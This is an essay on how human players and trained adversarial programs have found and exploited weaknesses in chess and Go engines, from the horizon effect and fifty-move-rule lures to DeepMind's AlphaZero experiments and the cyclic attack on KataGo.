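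Many engines still don't learn from the games they play. Stockfish, for example, keeps no record of its losses, so a user who runs it on one thread with a fixed search could keep beating it with the same game. In *personal experience regarding "self learning"* (2023), a forum member described training opening books that steer opponents into little-known positions where they fall into a trap or run out of time.

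### A test for a memorised win

To find out whether a human has a transferable strategy, the organisers can change the engine's setup one feature at a time and see whether the human keeps winning. They should first check how much the engine's play already varies by having it play automatic games from a few fixed positions and counting duplicates, as Ban suggested for programmers.

The thread count is the best setting to change first, because going from four threads to five alters the engine's replies without making it much stronger. If the human has only memorised a line that the engine has a 4% chance of repeating, they will win an average of 0.85 games out of 20. The chance of winning five or more is about 0.1%, so five wins would be strong evidence that the human is doing more than replaying one game.

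Changing the search limit needs more care because a longer search also makes the engine stronger. A change of about 5% is enough to disturb a memorised line. If the human still wins after that change but stops winning when the engine searches ten times as many positions, the human may have found a real weakness that deeper search corrects.

The organisers should then change the opening. A short trap with mostly forced replies could pass the earlier tests, and even changing the engine might not expose it. Schröder reported that the trap against Genius also worked on other programs, although it was a fixed sequence of moves. Starting the games from varied positions would prevent such a trap. The human should still be free to steer towards the type of position the strategy needs, since a plan for blocked positions might fail if every test game began with an open board.

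Playing a new version of the engine is the hardest test to interpret. Continued wins would show that the strategy transfers, but if the wins stopped, the strategy could still have been real against the old version, because the developers might have fixed the weakness it exploited.

Go programs have had weaknesses of both kinds. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), the researchers who trained an adversary against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, said they knew of no earlier way to beat a top program consistently, when it searched substantially, without repeating specific sequences, such as the key parts of a game it had lost. One weakness was Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a complicated opening sequence that many programs misplayed. Another was the ladder, a zigzag chase that can arise in many different games. Developers have added countermeasures to both,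 and neither now wins consistently against KataGo. The researchers' own cyclic attack, which captures a large ring of connected stones, needs no fixed sequence of moves.

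## How human players used to beat chess programs

Chess once had transferable strategies too. Until about 2006, strong players could sometimes beat the best programs with anti-computer chess, which meant steering the game into positions the programs misjudged, often with moves that would have been pointless against a strong human. Commentators now also use the term when a grandmaster plays an engine's second or third choice to surprise a human rival who has prepared for the first. That may beat the rival, but it gives no advantage over an engine.

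*Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses that players found by studying programs' games around 1990. The programs handled blocked positions badly. They rarely valued anything above a pawn, so they would take one even if doing so exposed their own king. They also failed to detect that a trapped piece would stay trapped. In quiet positions they often attacked too early and weakened themselves, so waiting could be an effective strategy. David Levy, an international master, used that approach against the program Cray Blitz in 1984 and described it as "do nothing but do it very well". He lost to a stronger machine, Deep Thought, in 1989.

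### The horizon effect

Many of these weaknesses came from limited search depth. A program that searches nine plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) scores the positions it reaches without examining the tenth ply. Hans Berliner, who later built the chess machine Hitech, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

The horizon effect can make a program lose material unnecessarily. Suppose a program searches eight plies ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop, worth three pawns, on the eighth. If it first gives up a pawn in a way that forces a reply, the loss of the bishop moves to the tenth ply, beyond the search. The program gives up the pawn because the search now shows a loss of one pawn instead of three. On its next turn, the loss of the bishop is back within the search, and the program may end up losing both the pawn and the bishop.

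Programmers reduced the problem by adding quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth while there are captures or other forcing moves to examine. This prevents a program from stopping its search in the middle of an exchange. It doesn't help against a slow build-up, which may contain no captures for many moves.

Eduard Nemeth, an amateur who specialised in beating programs, produced an extreme example in 2003 against an internal version of Fritz 8. Each side had five minutes for the whole game, and Fritz ran on a 600 MHz Pentium. Nemeth gave the moves, along with Fritz's scores, in the forum thread *How to beat chess computers by Eduard Nemeth*. Nemeth had White (K is a king) and opened with 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Bc4 Nf6. Two quiet pawn moves, 4.a3 and 5.g3, left his own pawn on e4 undefended. Fritz brought out its other knight with 4...Nc6 and then took the pawn with 5...Nxe4.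 Nemeth gave up a bishop to draw out Black's king:

6.Bxf7+ Kxf7 7.Qh5+ Ke6 8.Qg4+ Kd5 9.f3 Nd6

Two pawn sacrifices then lured the king deep into White's side of the board:

10.c4+ Kxc4 11.b3+ Kxb3 12.Bg5 Qe8+

From there it went on to capture a rook in the corner:

13.Ne2 Kb2 14.Nbc3 Kxa1 15.Kd2+

With the last of these moves, White's own king steps aside, which opens a line for the other rook to give check.

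| Fritz's move | Fritz's score for its own side, in pawns | Search depth, in plies |
|---|---|---|
| 5...Nxe4 | +1.81 | 10 |
| 7...Ke6 | +2.47 | 10 |
| 10...Kxc4 | +4.91 | 9 |
| 13...Kb2 | +8.16 | 9 |
| 14...Kxa1 | −4.41 | 9 |
| 15...Kb2 | loses to a forced mate in 9 | 8 |

On move 13, Fritz's evaluation put it eight pawns ahead, but Nemeth checkmated it 11 moves later. A nine-ply search covers only four or five moves by each side, too few to reach that checkmate.

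The sacrifice was bad chess. Black could have blocked the check with 7...g6. White would then win back the piece with 8.Qd5+ and 9.Qxe4, but Uri, who started the thread, conceded that Black should still win. Fritz instead moved its king to keep the extra piece.

Nemeth's plan worked in two openings and against two versions of Fritz. In 2001, in a five-minute game on the Playchess server, he had beaten Fritz 6 with the same idea from a different opening (1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4 3.h3). In that game too, Fritz took the pawn on e4, captured the bishop on f7 and brought its king to d5. But the plan depended on one specific mistake, which programmers could remove. By Nemeth's account, the next releases of Fritz 8 no longer took the pawn on e4, even in positions where taking it was good.

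We don't know how often the method worked. Another member of the thread asked Nemeth whether he published every game or only the highlights. In 2005, a commenter on the Chessgames page *eduard nemeth* joked that he could play a million games against a strong machine, win a handful and post only those.

### Kasparov against X3D Fritz

Blocked positions, where the pawns are locked together, caused trouble for a different reason. Programs of the time evaluated a position by adding up terms their programmers had chosen, such as material, king safety and the number of squares each piece could reach. In a blocked position, most moves barely changed this total. A useful plan might therefore score little better than moving a piece back and forth, especially if its benefits lay much further ahead than the program could search.

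Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, won this way on 16 November 2003 in the third game of a four-game match in New York. His opponent, X3D Fritz, ran on four 2.8 GHz processors. They played at tournament speed, which typically means two hours for the first 40 moves. Kasparov had White, and the game began 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nc3 d5 4.d4 c6. Kasparov then advanced his pawns on the queen's side, and Fritz replied in the centre:

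5.e3 a6 6.c5 Nbd7 7.b4 a5 8.b5 e5

Fritz soon closed the centre by pushing its e-pawn again, and Kasparov locked the queen's side two moves later:

9.Qa4 Qc7 10.Ba3 e4 11.Nd2 Be7 12.b6 Qd8

White's pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 now stood directly in front of Black's on b7, c6, d5 and e4, so none of the eight could advance. White could attack the weak black pawn on a5. Black's chances were on the other side of the board, where it could push its f-pawn to attack White's pawn chain and open lines for its pieces.

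Fritz never moved that pawn. In his notes to the game, *Kasparov,G (2830)*, Karsten Müller wondered whether the programmers had stopped Fritz from weakening its king's position. Fritz moved a bishop from e7 to d6 and back again on the next move. One of its knights went from d7 to b8, back to d7, and then through f8 and g6 to e7. Meanwhile, Kasparov took the a5 pawn on move 16, walked his king to safety behind the pawns, and gave the pawn back on move 29 to create a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). He broke through on move 43, when he captured another pawn on a6, more than 50 plies after taking the one on a5.

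Fritz's team resigned two moves later. According to ChessBase, the company that sells Fritz, the program still scored its position as only about a pawn and a half worse than White's. But it had no way to stop White from doubling rooks on the a-file and invading.

The Washington Times (2003) compared Kasparov's win over Fritz with a game from the 1948 world championship, in which Paul Keres, playing Black against Samuel Reshevsky, reached nearly the same pawn structure and won. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, suspected that Keres's win had misled Fritz's programmers when they chose its stored opening moves. If so, Kasparov won partly because of a poor choice that Fritz's team could correct before the next match.

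The general approach did work for other grandmasters. Loek van Wely beat a version of Fritz at the 2000 Dutch championship by closing the position and slowly preparing an attack on the king. Fritz's team resigned after 25 moves, before the attack had begun. But later that year van Wely lost two and drew two of four faster games against Fritz, played with 25 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. Harding thought such wins take "a very strong player" and come only occasionally.

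Kasparov's results support this. Three days before the win, he also reached a closed position against X3D Fritz. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* reports that it was the kind of position he had hoped for. Then, short of time, he moved the wrong rook, left the other undefended, and lost. The match ended 2–2. In 1997, he avoided his usual openings to exploit the supposed weaknesses of IBM's Deep Blue, and lost that match.

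Kasparov and Fritz were also about equal in strength in 2003, with published ratings for the game of 2830 and 2807. A plan that sometimes produces an easy win is valuable against an equal opponent, even if it fails in other games. But a human facing an engine 800 or 1,000 points stronger also needs to survive all the positions in which the plan doesn't work.

### Nakamura, Rybka and the fifty-move rule

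Engines that misjudged blocked positions could still be hard to beat, because such positions often lead to a draw. Some players found a way to use the prospect of a draw to lure engines into mistakes.

A player can claim a draw if neither side has captured anything or moved a pawn in the last 50 moves. An engine that has won material scores its position above zero, and a draw scores zero. As the fiftieth move approaches, the engine will move a pawn to avoid the draw if it still scores the resulting position above zero. If it has overrated its position, this pawn move may be the mistake its opponent is waiting for.

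Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, won this way against Rybka, then the strongest engine, on the Internet Chess Club in 2008. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura had Black and let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked. He then gave up both of his rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka had gained material, but rooks are of little use without open lines. To avoid the fifty-move draw, Rybka pushed a pawn and opened the position. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

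The time limit mattered a great deal. Three minutes over 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move. A human can play that quickly when there is nothing to calculate, but Rybka was in severe time trouble when the position opened, and according to Copeland it missed a way to draw.

Two games that Nemeth posted follow the same pattern. In 2006, he played the engine Spike with ten minutes each and three seconds added per move. Spike won a rook for a knight and scored itself about three pawns ahead, while Nemeth moved his pieces back and forth behind a blocked position. Spike pushed a pawn on move 90 and then not again until move 140, the last chance to avoid the draw. It pushed two more on moves 189 and 190. Its score stayed at about 3.2 pawns until move 234, then dropped to about 2.0 over the next few moves, presumably because its search could now reach the draw. On move 240, again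 at the last chance, it gave a pawn away. In 2007, the engine Hiarcs also gave up a pawn just before the limit in a 190-move draw.

The method therefore worked against at least three engines, and other people could use it too. Copeland recalls watching masters on the server, including the grandmasters Nakamura and Alexander Rustemov, find such strategies by trial and error, which was possible because Rybka repeated its mistakes from game to game.

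If anti-computer play produced any result reliably, it was draws. *More on computers and humans* (Mackenzie, 2008) relays an account from a reader who watched Nakamura give up material for a blockade in several very fast games. Nakamura drew them under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. His rating on the server was about 3300 and the engine's was about 3600, so his expected score was 0.15 per game and each draw raised his rating. Nemeth's draw with Hiarcs was even further above expectation, since their server ratings were 2013 and 3234. Nemeth also beat Spike, but only because the engine ran out of time while it was more than two pawns ahead by its own evaluation.

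### Match records

For about a decade, humans and programs met in regular tournaments. The Harvard Cup matched American grandmasters against programs, with 25 minutes per side. Müller and Schaeffer give these totals:

| Year | Grandmasters | Programs | Grandmasters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 13½ | 2½ | 84% |
| 1991 | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 1992 | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| 1993 | 27 | 9 | 75% |
| 1994 | 29½ | 18½ | 61% |
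| 1995 | 23½ | 12½ | 65% |

The Aegon tournaments in The Hague included players of more varied strength. The humans won 53–43 in 1988, but the programs finished ahead for the first time in 1993, by 98½ to 93½. The 1994 event was a tie, and the programs won the last three, although more grandmasters played by then.

The grandmasters were better at chess than most of the programs, so these totals don't isolate the effect of anti-computer play. The records of individual specialists are more informative. David Bronstein, who had played for the world championship in 1951, lost to Hitech at Aegon in 1990. He then studied how to play against machines and scored 11½ out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 events combined. This is about as close as anyone came to winning reliably, though some of his opponents were ordinary home-computer programs.

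Bronstein preferred complications to relying on closed positions. He would give up a pawn so that the program would overrate its position and play too ambitiously while he attacked its king. In a 1993 win over Hitech, material looked equal after the program captured a pawn with its rook, but the rook was trapped. Müller and Schaeffer note that Hitech didn't detect this.

Joel Benjamin, one of the best anti-computer players, had 14 wins, five draws and no losses in the Harvard Cup before losing a game to Chessmaster 4000 in 1995. IBM hired him to improve Deep Blue's chess, and he helped remove the weaknesses he had exploited.

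Others followed the standard advice and lost. Susan Polgar went into an endgame against MChess Pro in 1995, when many players expected programs to play endgames badly, and the program outplayed her. Alexander Shabalov chose an unusual second move against WChess in 1994 to get it out of its stored openings, but WChess sacrificed a pawn for active pieces and won.

By the early 2000s, even world champions could only draw their matches against chess programs. Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew a six-game match with Deep Junior and a four-game match with X3D Fritz in 2003. Over these 18 games, each side won four and ten were draws. Against Deep Fritz, Kramnik exchanged queens early to reduce the scope for tactics, which helped him win two of the first three games. He then lost one game by blundering a piece and another after a speculative sacrifice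 that led to the kind of tactics he had been avoiding. In 2006 he lost a second match with Deep Fritz, the last major match of its kind. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Kramnik writes that humans had no chance by about 2010.

### Why the methods stopped working

As programs searched faster, they detected many of the shorter traps. Spike examined about a million positions per second against Nemeth in 2006 and typically searched about 15 plies. Stockfish 18 can search about 500 times as fast. If each additional ply doubles the work, the extra speed alone adds about nine plies.

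The programs have also improved. *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* describes a 2026 test in which goni-K26 ran Stockfish 18 against Houdini 6, a leading engine of the late 2010s, on the same processor. Stockfish had a hundredth of Houdini's time and still won 65.5 to 34.5, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 110 points.

But Kasparov's plan took more than 50 plies, so deeper search alone might not have revealed it. The program also needed a better evaluation of blocked positions. At first, programmers added this by hand. For the 1997 match, Deep Blue's team wrote a function that gave credit for rooks on closed files that the machine could open later. Neural networks removed the need to write each rule. A network trained on millions of scored positions can learn that a rook behind locked pawns is worth less than usual, or that a pawn push on one side of the board is urgent. An engine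 that evaluates positions this way can also avoid closing the position.

Some engines have had a contempt setting, which scores a draw as a small loss. It can keep an engine out of blocked, drawish positions against a weaker opponent. But it also encourages the engine to take risks to avoid a draw, so it helps only if the engine judges those risks well. Nakamura beat Rybka because it took such risks.

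Reaching a good position was also no longer enough. In the Nemeth thread, a player called M Ansari said he had once had considerable success with a stonewall, a fixed wall of central pawns, followed by an attack on the king once the program had committed its pieces to the other side. Against newer engines running on four processor cores, Ansari could still sometimes get a big advantage from the opening, but the engine would eventually outplay him. Today's engines still misjudge some fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can keep the stronger side out indefinitely, but a fortress normally only secures a draw.

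Recent claims of success are weak evidence. In a Lichess post, *How I won Stockfish level 8 from the starting chess position?!?!?!*, a hobbyist credits a win to a solid, closed opening. Level 8 is the site's highest computer setting, but it limits how long Stockfish can calculate, and the post describes only one win. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster assisted by an old version of Rybka didn't expect to beat Stockfish 5, from 2014, even though it had no stored openings. There seems to be no public record of anyone repeatedly beating a current engine at full strength from the normal starting position. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that even Nakamura lost a series of blitz games 14–2 in 2025 to a version of Leela that started each game without a knight.

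## Training a program to beat AlphaZero at chess and Go

Nakamura and other players found the weaknesses of chess programs by trial and error. A program can do the same over far more games by playing one engine repeatedly and training on the results. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in several games between 2020 and 2022. Their program's opponents at Go included AlphaZero. Its chess opponents were weak, but the chess experiments still seem to be the most direct published attempt to learn a best response to a chess program.

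### How the adversary learns

The victim in these experiments is a program whose network no longer changes. The adversary plays against it and runs a tree search much like Leela's before each move. An ordinary engine searches as if its opponent evaluated positions the way it does, but the adversary's search takes the opponent's replies from the victim's own policy.

Suppose a sacrifice loses to one reply and wins against all the others, and the victim's policy gives the good reply a probability of 20%. An ordinary search would settle on the good reply and score the sacrifice near 0. The adversary's search scores it at about 0.8, so the adversary will try it in a real game.

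The adversary's network learns from the finished games in the same way as Leela's, except that the opponent is the victim. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − V)² − Σ q(a) log P(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and V is the network's prediction of it. For each move a, q(a) is the share of the search that went to it and P(a) is the probability the network's policy gave it. The first two terms train V to match z and P to match q, and the last keeps the network's weights θ small.

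The adversary plans its moves with only an approximate model of the victim. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that simulating a victim's full search multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of positions the victim examines before each move, which was 800 in the Go experiments. Timbers and colleagues avoided this by having the adversary plan with the victim's policy network alone, without simulating the victim's search. The victim still searched in the actual games, so the adversary could learn from the results where its plans had failed.

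They first tested the method on games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response. Against deliberately imperfect strategies in seven card and pursuit games, the adversary won 94.9 to 99.9% of what the exact best response would have. The method therefore works when training can cover most of the game, but training cannot cover most of chess.

### Why the win rate is only a lower bound

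A best response scores at least as well as any strategy that training happens to find. Let b be its average score against the victim, with equal numbers of games as each colour, and let s be the adversary's score. Perfect play by both sides averages ½ over the two colours, so

exploitability = b − ½ ≥ s − ½

An adversary that wins 90% of its games and loses the rest shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. An adversary that draws every game scores ½, as a perfect copy of the victim would, and shows only that exploitability is at least 0, which is true of every player.

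The bound holds even if the adversary predicts the victim's replies badly, because s is measured in real games. Poor predictions only lower s. But s is estimated from a limited number of games, so it can come out too high by chance. In one tiny poker game, Timbers and colleagues measured 103.9% of the exact value. A true result can't exceed 100%, and they attributed the excess to random sampling.

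### The chess experiments

Against its easiest chess opponent, which chose moves at random, the adversary earned 90% of the highest possible reward, compared with 100% in Go. Any beginner who can checkmate would beat a random player, so the missing 10% probably came from draws rather than losses.

An early draft of the paper describes a slightly harder victim, whose network had trained on chess for a week with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and was never meant to be strong. The adversary lost a few games at the start and none after that. When the researchers restricted the adversary's training, its average reward fell to 0, the same as drawing every game.

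The adversary trained on at most 100,000 games of chess. In that draft, Timbers and colleagues left strong opponents in large games to future work. A competent player would probably beat both chess victims, so the adversary may have won only because it had learned to play better chess than they did. Its wins are not evidence that the method can find a weakness in a strong engine.

### How draws hide the wins

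An untrained adversary loses almost every game against a competent victim. If it loses every game, its network learns to predict a loss in every position, and the search has no basis for choosing one move over another.

In chess, the adversary can improve by learning to draw, but it may then get stuck. Once every game is a draw, the network can make (z − V)² equal to zero by predicting ½ everywhere, and the results contain no information about which moves bring a win closer. Go has no draws under the usual computer rules, so a Go adversary cannot get stuck in this way.

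Draws also make up a larger share of the training positions than of the games, because they last longer. Against the A2C victim, the average draw took 440 plies and the average win 116. If the adversary wins half its games and draws the rest, 79% of the positions come from draws. If it wins one game in 1,000, only about one position in 3,800 comes from a win. A training batch of 2,048 positions, the size that Timbers and colleagues used later, would then contain an average of about 0.5 positions from wins.

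The difference in length distorted the reported results. The draft averaged rewards over positions instead of games, so an adversary with 50% wins and 50% draws would have appeared to score 21%. Early in training, the average was briefly too high instead, because the won games finished first. Timbers and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said they would correct it.

### The results in Go

The first Go adversary exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game finishes when both players pass, and they then count their territory. AlphaZero misjudged the value of passing near the end, and the adversary learned to take advantage of this. The trick has no direct equivalent in chess, where players can't pass and don't count territory. The closest parallel is probably the fifty-move rule, which Nakamura used to lure Rybka into a mistake.

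In the version published in 2022, Timbers and colleagues tested two AlphaZero-style Go victims, each with 800 visits per move. One had learned to evaluate positions by predicting the game's final result, and the other by predicting an estimate of the position's value 25 steps later. The adversary won roughly 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second. But when the two victims played each other, the first won only 23.25% of the games, which corresponds to a rating 207 points lower. The first victim therefore seemed less exploitable, even though it was the weaker player.

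Timbers and colleagues argue from this that developers who compare two programs only by their head-to-head results may choose the one that is easier to exploit. That warning is sensible, but the adversary's win rates don't establish which victim was more exploitable. The stronger victim beat the weaker one in 76.75% of games, so a best response to the weaker victim must win at least that often, far more than the adversary's 20%. The adversary's 40% against the stronger victim was also less than the 50% that a copy of that victim would have scored. The win rates do show how much the adversary could learn in a fixed amount of training, and by that measure the weaker victim was harder to exploit.

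The adversary did much better when it trained on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. It began against AlphaZero with one visit per move and kept its trained network as the number of visits rose to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as showing win rates of 90% against a victim without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the victim was at least as strong as one of the world's top 200 professionals, and possibly superhuman.

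Even 65% is more than a copy of the victim would score. But the paper doesn't report how the adversary did against other opponents, so the adversary might simply have been a better Go player. Wang and colleagues suggest testing this by looking for a third player who loses to the victim but beats the adversary. If such a player exists, the adversary probably wins by exploiting a specific weakness in the victim.

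Nobody could have learned the strategy from the published paper, because it neither describes the winning plan nor includes the games. Adam Gleave, one of the KataGo attackers, had encouraged the DeepMind team to publish full game records, but wrote in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team seemed to have moved on to other projects. Gleave suspected that the team's exploit differed from the cyclic attack, because the final position shown in an earlier version of the paper didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring of stones.

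For chess, the published paper gives only the result against random moves. It reports no games against AlphaZero and doesn't mention trying the curriculum in chess, although training against gradually stronger opponents could also help a chess adversary find its first wins.

### What a failed search shows

When an adversary fails to win, the victim may have no weakness the adversary could exploit, or training may not have found one. The win rate alone is not enough to tell which. If the adversary draws every game, the victim's exploitability could still be anywhere from 0 to the maximum of ½.

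According to Gleave, the team attacking KataGo had blocked an early trick that relied on passing and was beginning to doubt that its method could beat the improved version. They considered cancelling the adversary's training run but let it continue because some of their graphics cards were idle. A few days later the adversary found a strategy that worked, and its win rate jumped.

The same group later alternated between training KataGo to resist an adversary and training the adversary to overcome the new defence (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). Three of the nine adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, but the last adversary could beat every version in the series. The group concluded that the three adversaries had got stuck in training, and that the versions they trained on were no more robust than the final version.

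A chess adversary could get more wins to learn from by starting against a weaker victim. Researchers could begin with a victim that searches very little, as Timbers and colleagues did in Go. They could also start with one of Leela's early networks and move to later ones as the adversary improves, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo's networks.

Another option is to train the network on extra prediction tasks, so that it can learn even from games it doesn't win. KataGo's network is trained to predict the opponent's next move and which player will own each point on the board. Wang and colleagues credit these tasks with helping their adversary learn from its early losses. A chess network could also predict the victim's next move, although chess has no equivalent of owning a point.

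Researchers could also count a draw as a loss during training. The adversary would then have no reason to settle for draws, but it would still need to find some wins.

A failed search would be more informative if the method had already found a known weakness of similar difficulty. Researchers could, for example, alter a chess engine so that it misjudges one type of blocked position, then check whether the adversary learns to reach such positions and win. A later failure against the unaltered engine would be some evidence that it has no weakness that is as easy to find if the adversary had found the planted one, but very little evidence if it had not.

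### Attempts against Leela and Stockfish

In 2022, Gleave wrote in the Reddit discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that the team behind the KataGo attack planned to test whether a similar attack would work against Leela Chess Zero. The paper by Wang and colleagues leaves other games to future work, and the 2024 follow-up covers only Go. The team seems to have published no result against Leela, and there seems to be no published adversary from 2025 or 2026 trained against Leela or Stockfish. A team might not have published a failed attack, so we can infer little from the lack of published results.

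Leela is easier to attack this way than Stockfish because anyone can download its network, and the adversary can query the network's policy for likely replies. Stockfish has no policy network, only an evaluation and a search. For such victims, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the victim and using its predictions during the adversary's search. The networks that already imitate Stockfish could fill this role. Their mistakes would weaken the adversary, but the test would still be valid if it were played against the real Stockfish.

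Playing enough games would take a lot of computing time, but it would be possible. If Stockfish makes 80 moves per game and spends a tenth of a second on each, a million games take about 93 days on one processor. At ten seconds per move they take about 25 years, or nine days on 1,000 processors. A curriculum could use short searches for most of the games and save long searches for the end.

Leela enthusiasts proposed something similar years ago. An undated post, *Anti-Stockfish Leela Project*, proposed training a Leela network specifically against the development version of Stockfish. The author expected the network to need some playing strength at first, so it would not start from random moves. Stockfish's searches would start very short and grow longer as training progressed. The author expected the network to find holes in Stockfish's evaluation, which Stockfish's developers could then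 repair.

A network called AntiFish did appear, but it is unclear whether its training followed this plan. In the forum thread *AntiFish 1.0 (Mark 289)* (2019), the tester Ingo Weidner reported on games against a development version of Stockfish, with 15 minutes per side plus five seconds per move. An earlier version of AntiFish, 275, had only matched an ordinary Leela network, and Weidner hoped that version 289 would do better.

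The Stockfish version in that test did not yet have a neural network, so the result is weak evidence about current versions. It also doesn't show whether AntiFish had learned anything specific to Stockfish. If AntiFish matched the ordinary network's score against Stockfish but lost to other engines that the ordinary network could beat, that would suggest it had. If it was as strong as the ordinary network against every opponent, it had probably learned to play chess well in general, without learning a special way to beat Stockfish.

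## The program trained to beat KataGo at Go

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its Go games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and they published the games. KataGo is a free program that David Wu released in 2019 and that volunteers have since helped to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strongest network at the time of their study played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used more than about 128 visits per move.

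### Liberties, capture and living groups

Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Most living groups enclose two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and captures nothing. A surrounded group without room for two eyes is dead unless it can break out or capture some of the stones around it first. When two groups race to capture each other, each player fills one of the other's liberties per turn, so the group with more liberties usually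 wins.

Under the usual computer rules, once both players pass in a row, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in a region that touches only their colour. White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second.

### How the adversary trained

Wang and colleagues allowed themselves what they call gray-box access to KataGo. They could give its network any position and read the output, but they didn't use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program with a policy network has at least this much access.

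The adversary's search works much like the one in DeepMind's experiments. On its own turns it chooses moves with a formula close to Leela's, and on KataGo's turns it draws a reply at random from KataGo's policy. It averages its evaluations only over finished games and positions where the adversary is to move. The adversary's network trained only on its own turns, because training on KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

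This ignores the victim's own search, so Wang and colleagues also tried simulating that search in full. The full simulation helped an earlier version of the adversary, but the final version did just as well without it against victims with up to 128 visits.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, used about a 48th as much computation per position, and started from random weights. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an old, weak KataGo network so that it had a chance of winning, and switched to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once they reached the strongest network, they let KataGo search, starting at two visits per move and raising the number whenever the adversary won 75% of its games, eventually to 131,072.

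Simple fixed strategies did far worse than the trained program. The team tried random moves, moves around the edge of the board, and mirroring KataGo's moves across the diagonal. The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White when KataGo played without search, but none of the strategies did well once KataGo had at least four visits.

### The passing exploit

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early. According to the project page *Pass attack*, the adversary took one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and left some weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its whole corner, while KataGo scored nothing for the empty points in its area that also bordered the adversary's stones.

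This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 34.1 million steps and 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move in each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points, though it was one move away from a loss that averaged 86 points.

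Some Go players doubted that this was a real exploit, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Two humans would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, removed them, and declared KataGo the winner. Tony Wang, one of the researchers, replied that KataGo had trained under the rules it lost by. Wu estimated that these rules, or close variants of them, covered between a few percent and 20% of KataGo's training games. The team had also turned off the optional settings that make KataGo pass as humans would expect. KataGo did make a mistake under the rules it was playing by, but it has little bearing on ordinary Go.

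A small amount of search also corrects the error. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of its games, but 88% when the adversary simulated its search exactly. With 16 visits, it lost only 8% even when the adversary did this.

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to force the adversary to find a better strategy. The patched version could not pass until its only legal moves were inside territory it could never lose. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both had 2,048 visits.

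But the patch created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. The patched KataGo sometimes had to move there because it wasn't allowed to pass. One adversary, which the team had trained starting from an early KataGo network's weights, consistently beat the patched version by setting up such standoffs. It lost to the unpatched version, which is why the next adversary's results against that version matter.

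### Win rates and training cost

The second adversary found the cyclic attack, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. The scoring objection doesn't apply to it, because captured stones are lost under human rules too. It also works without the patch:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
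| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 visits throughout, so in the last row KataGo examined about 17,000 times as many positions. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, still more than half.

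The project page *Cyclic attack* gives the final adversary's training as 545 million steps. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, looked through sample games from different stages:

| Training steps | What the adversary did |
|---|---|
| Early | Beat an early KataGo network with no consistent plan that Pelrine could identify |
| About 220 million | Beat the strongest network without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties |
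| About 270 million | Mostly used the cyclic attack, but still struggled against search |
| About 500 million | Began to win consistently against 4,096 visits |

The attack at 220 million steps surrounded a large KataGo group with single stones that KataGo could capture immediately. KataGo often failed to detect that the group was about to run out of liberties. The group was usually not a ring, and KataGo could normally save it until the move before the capture. A short search was enough to find the danger, so the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits stayed near zero.

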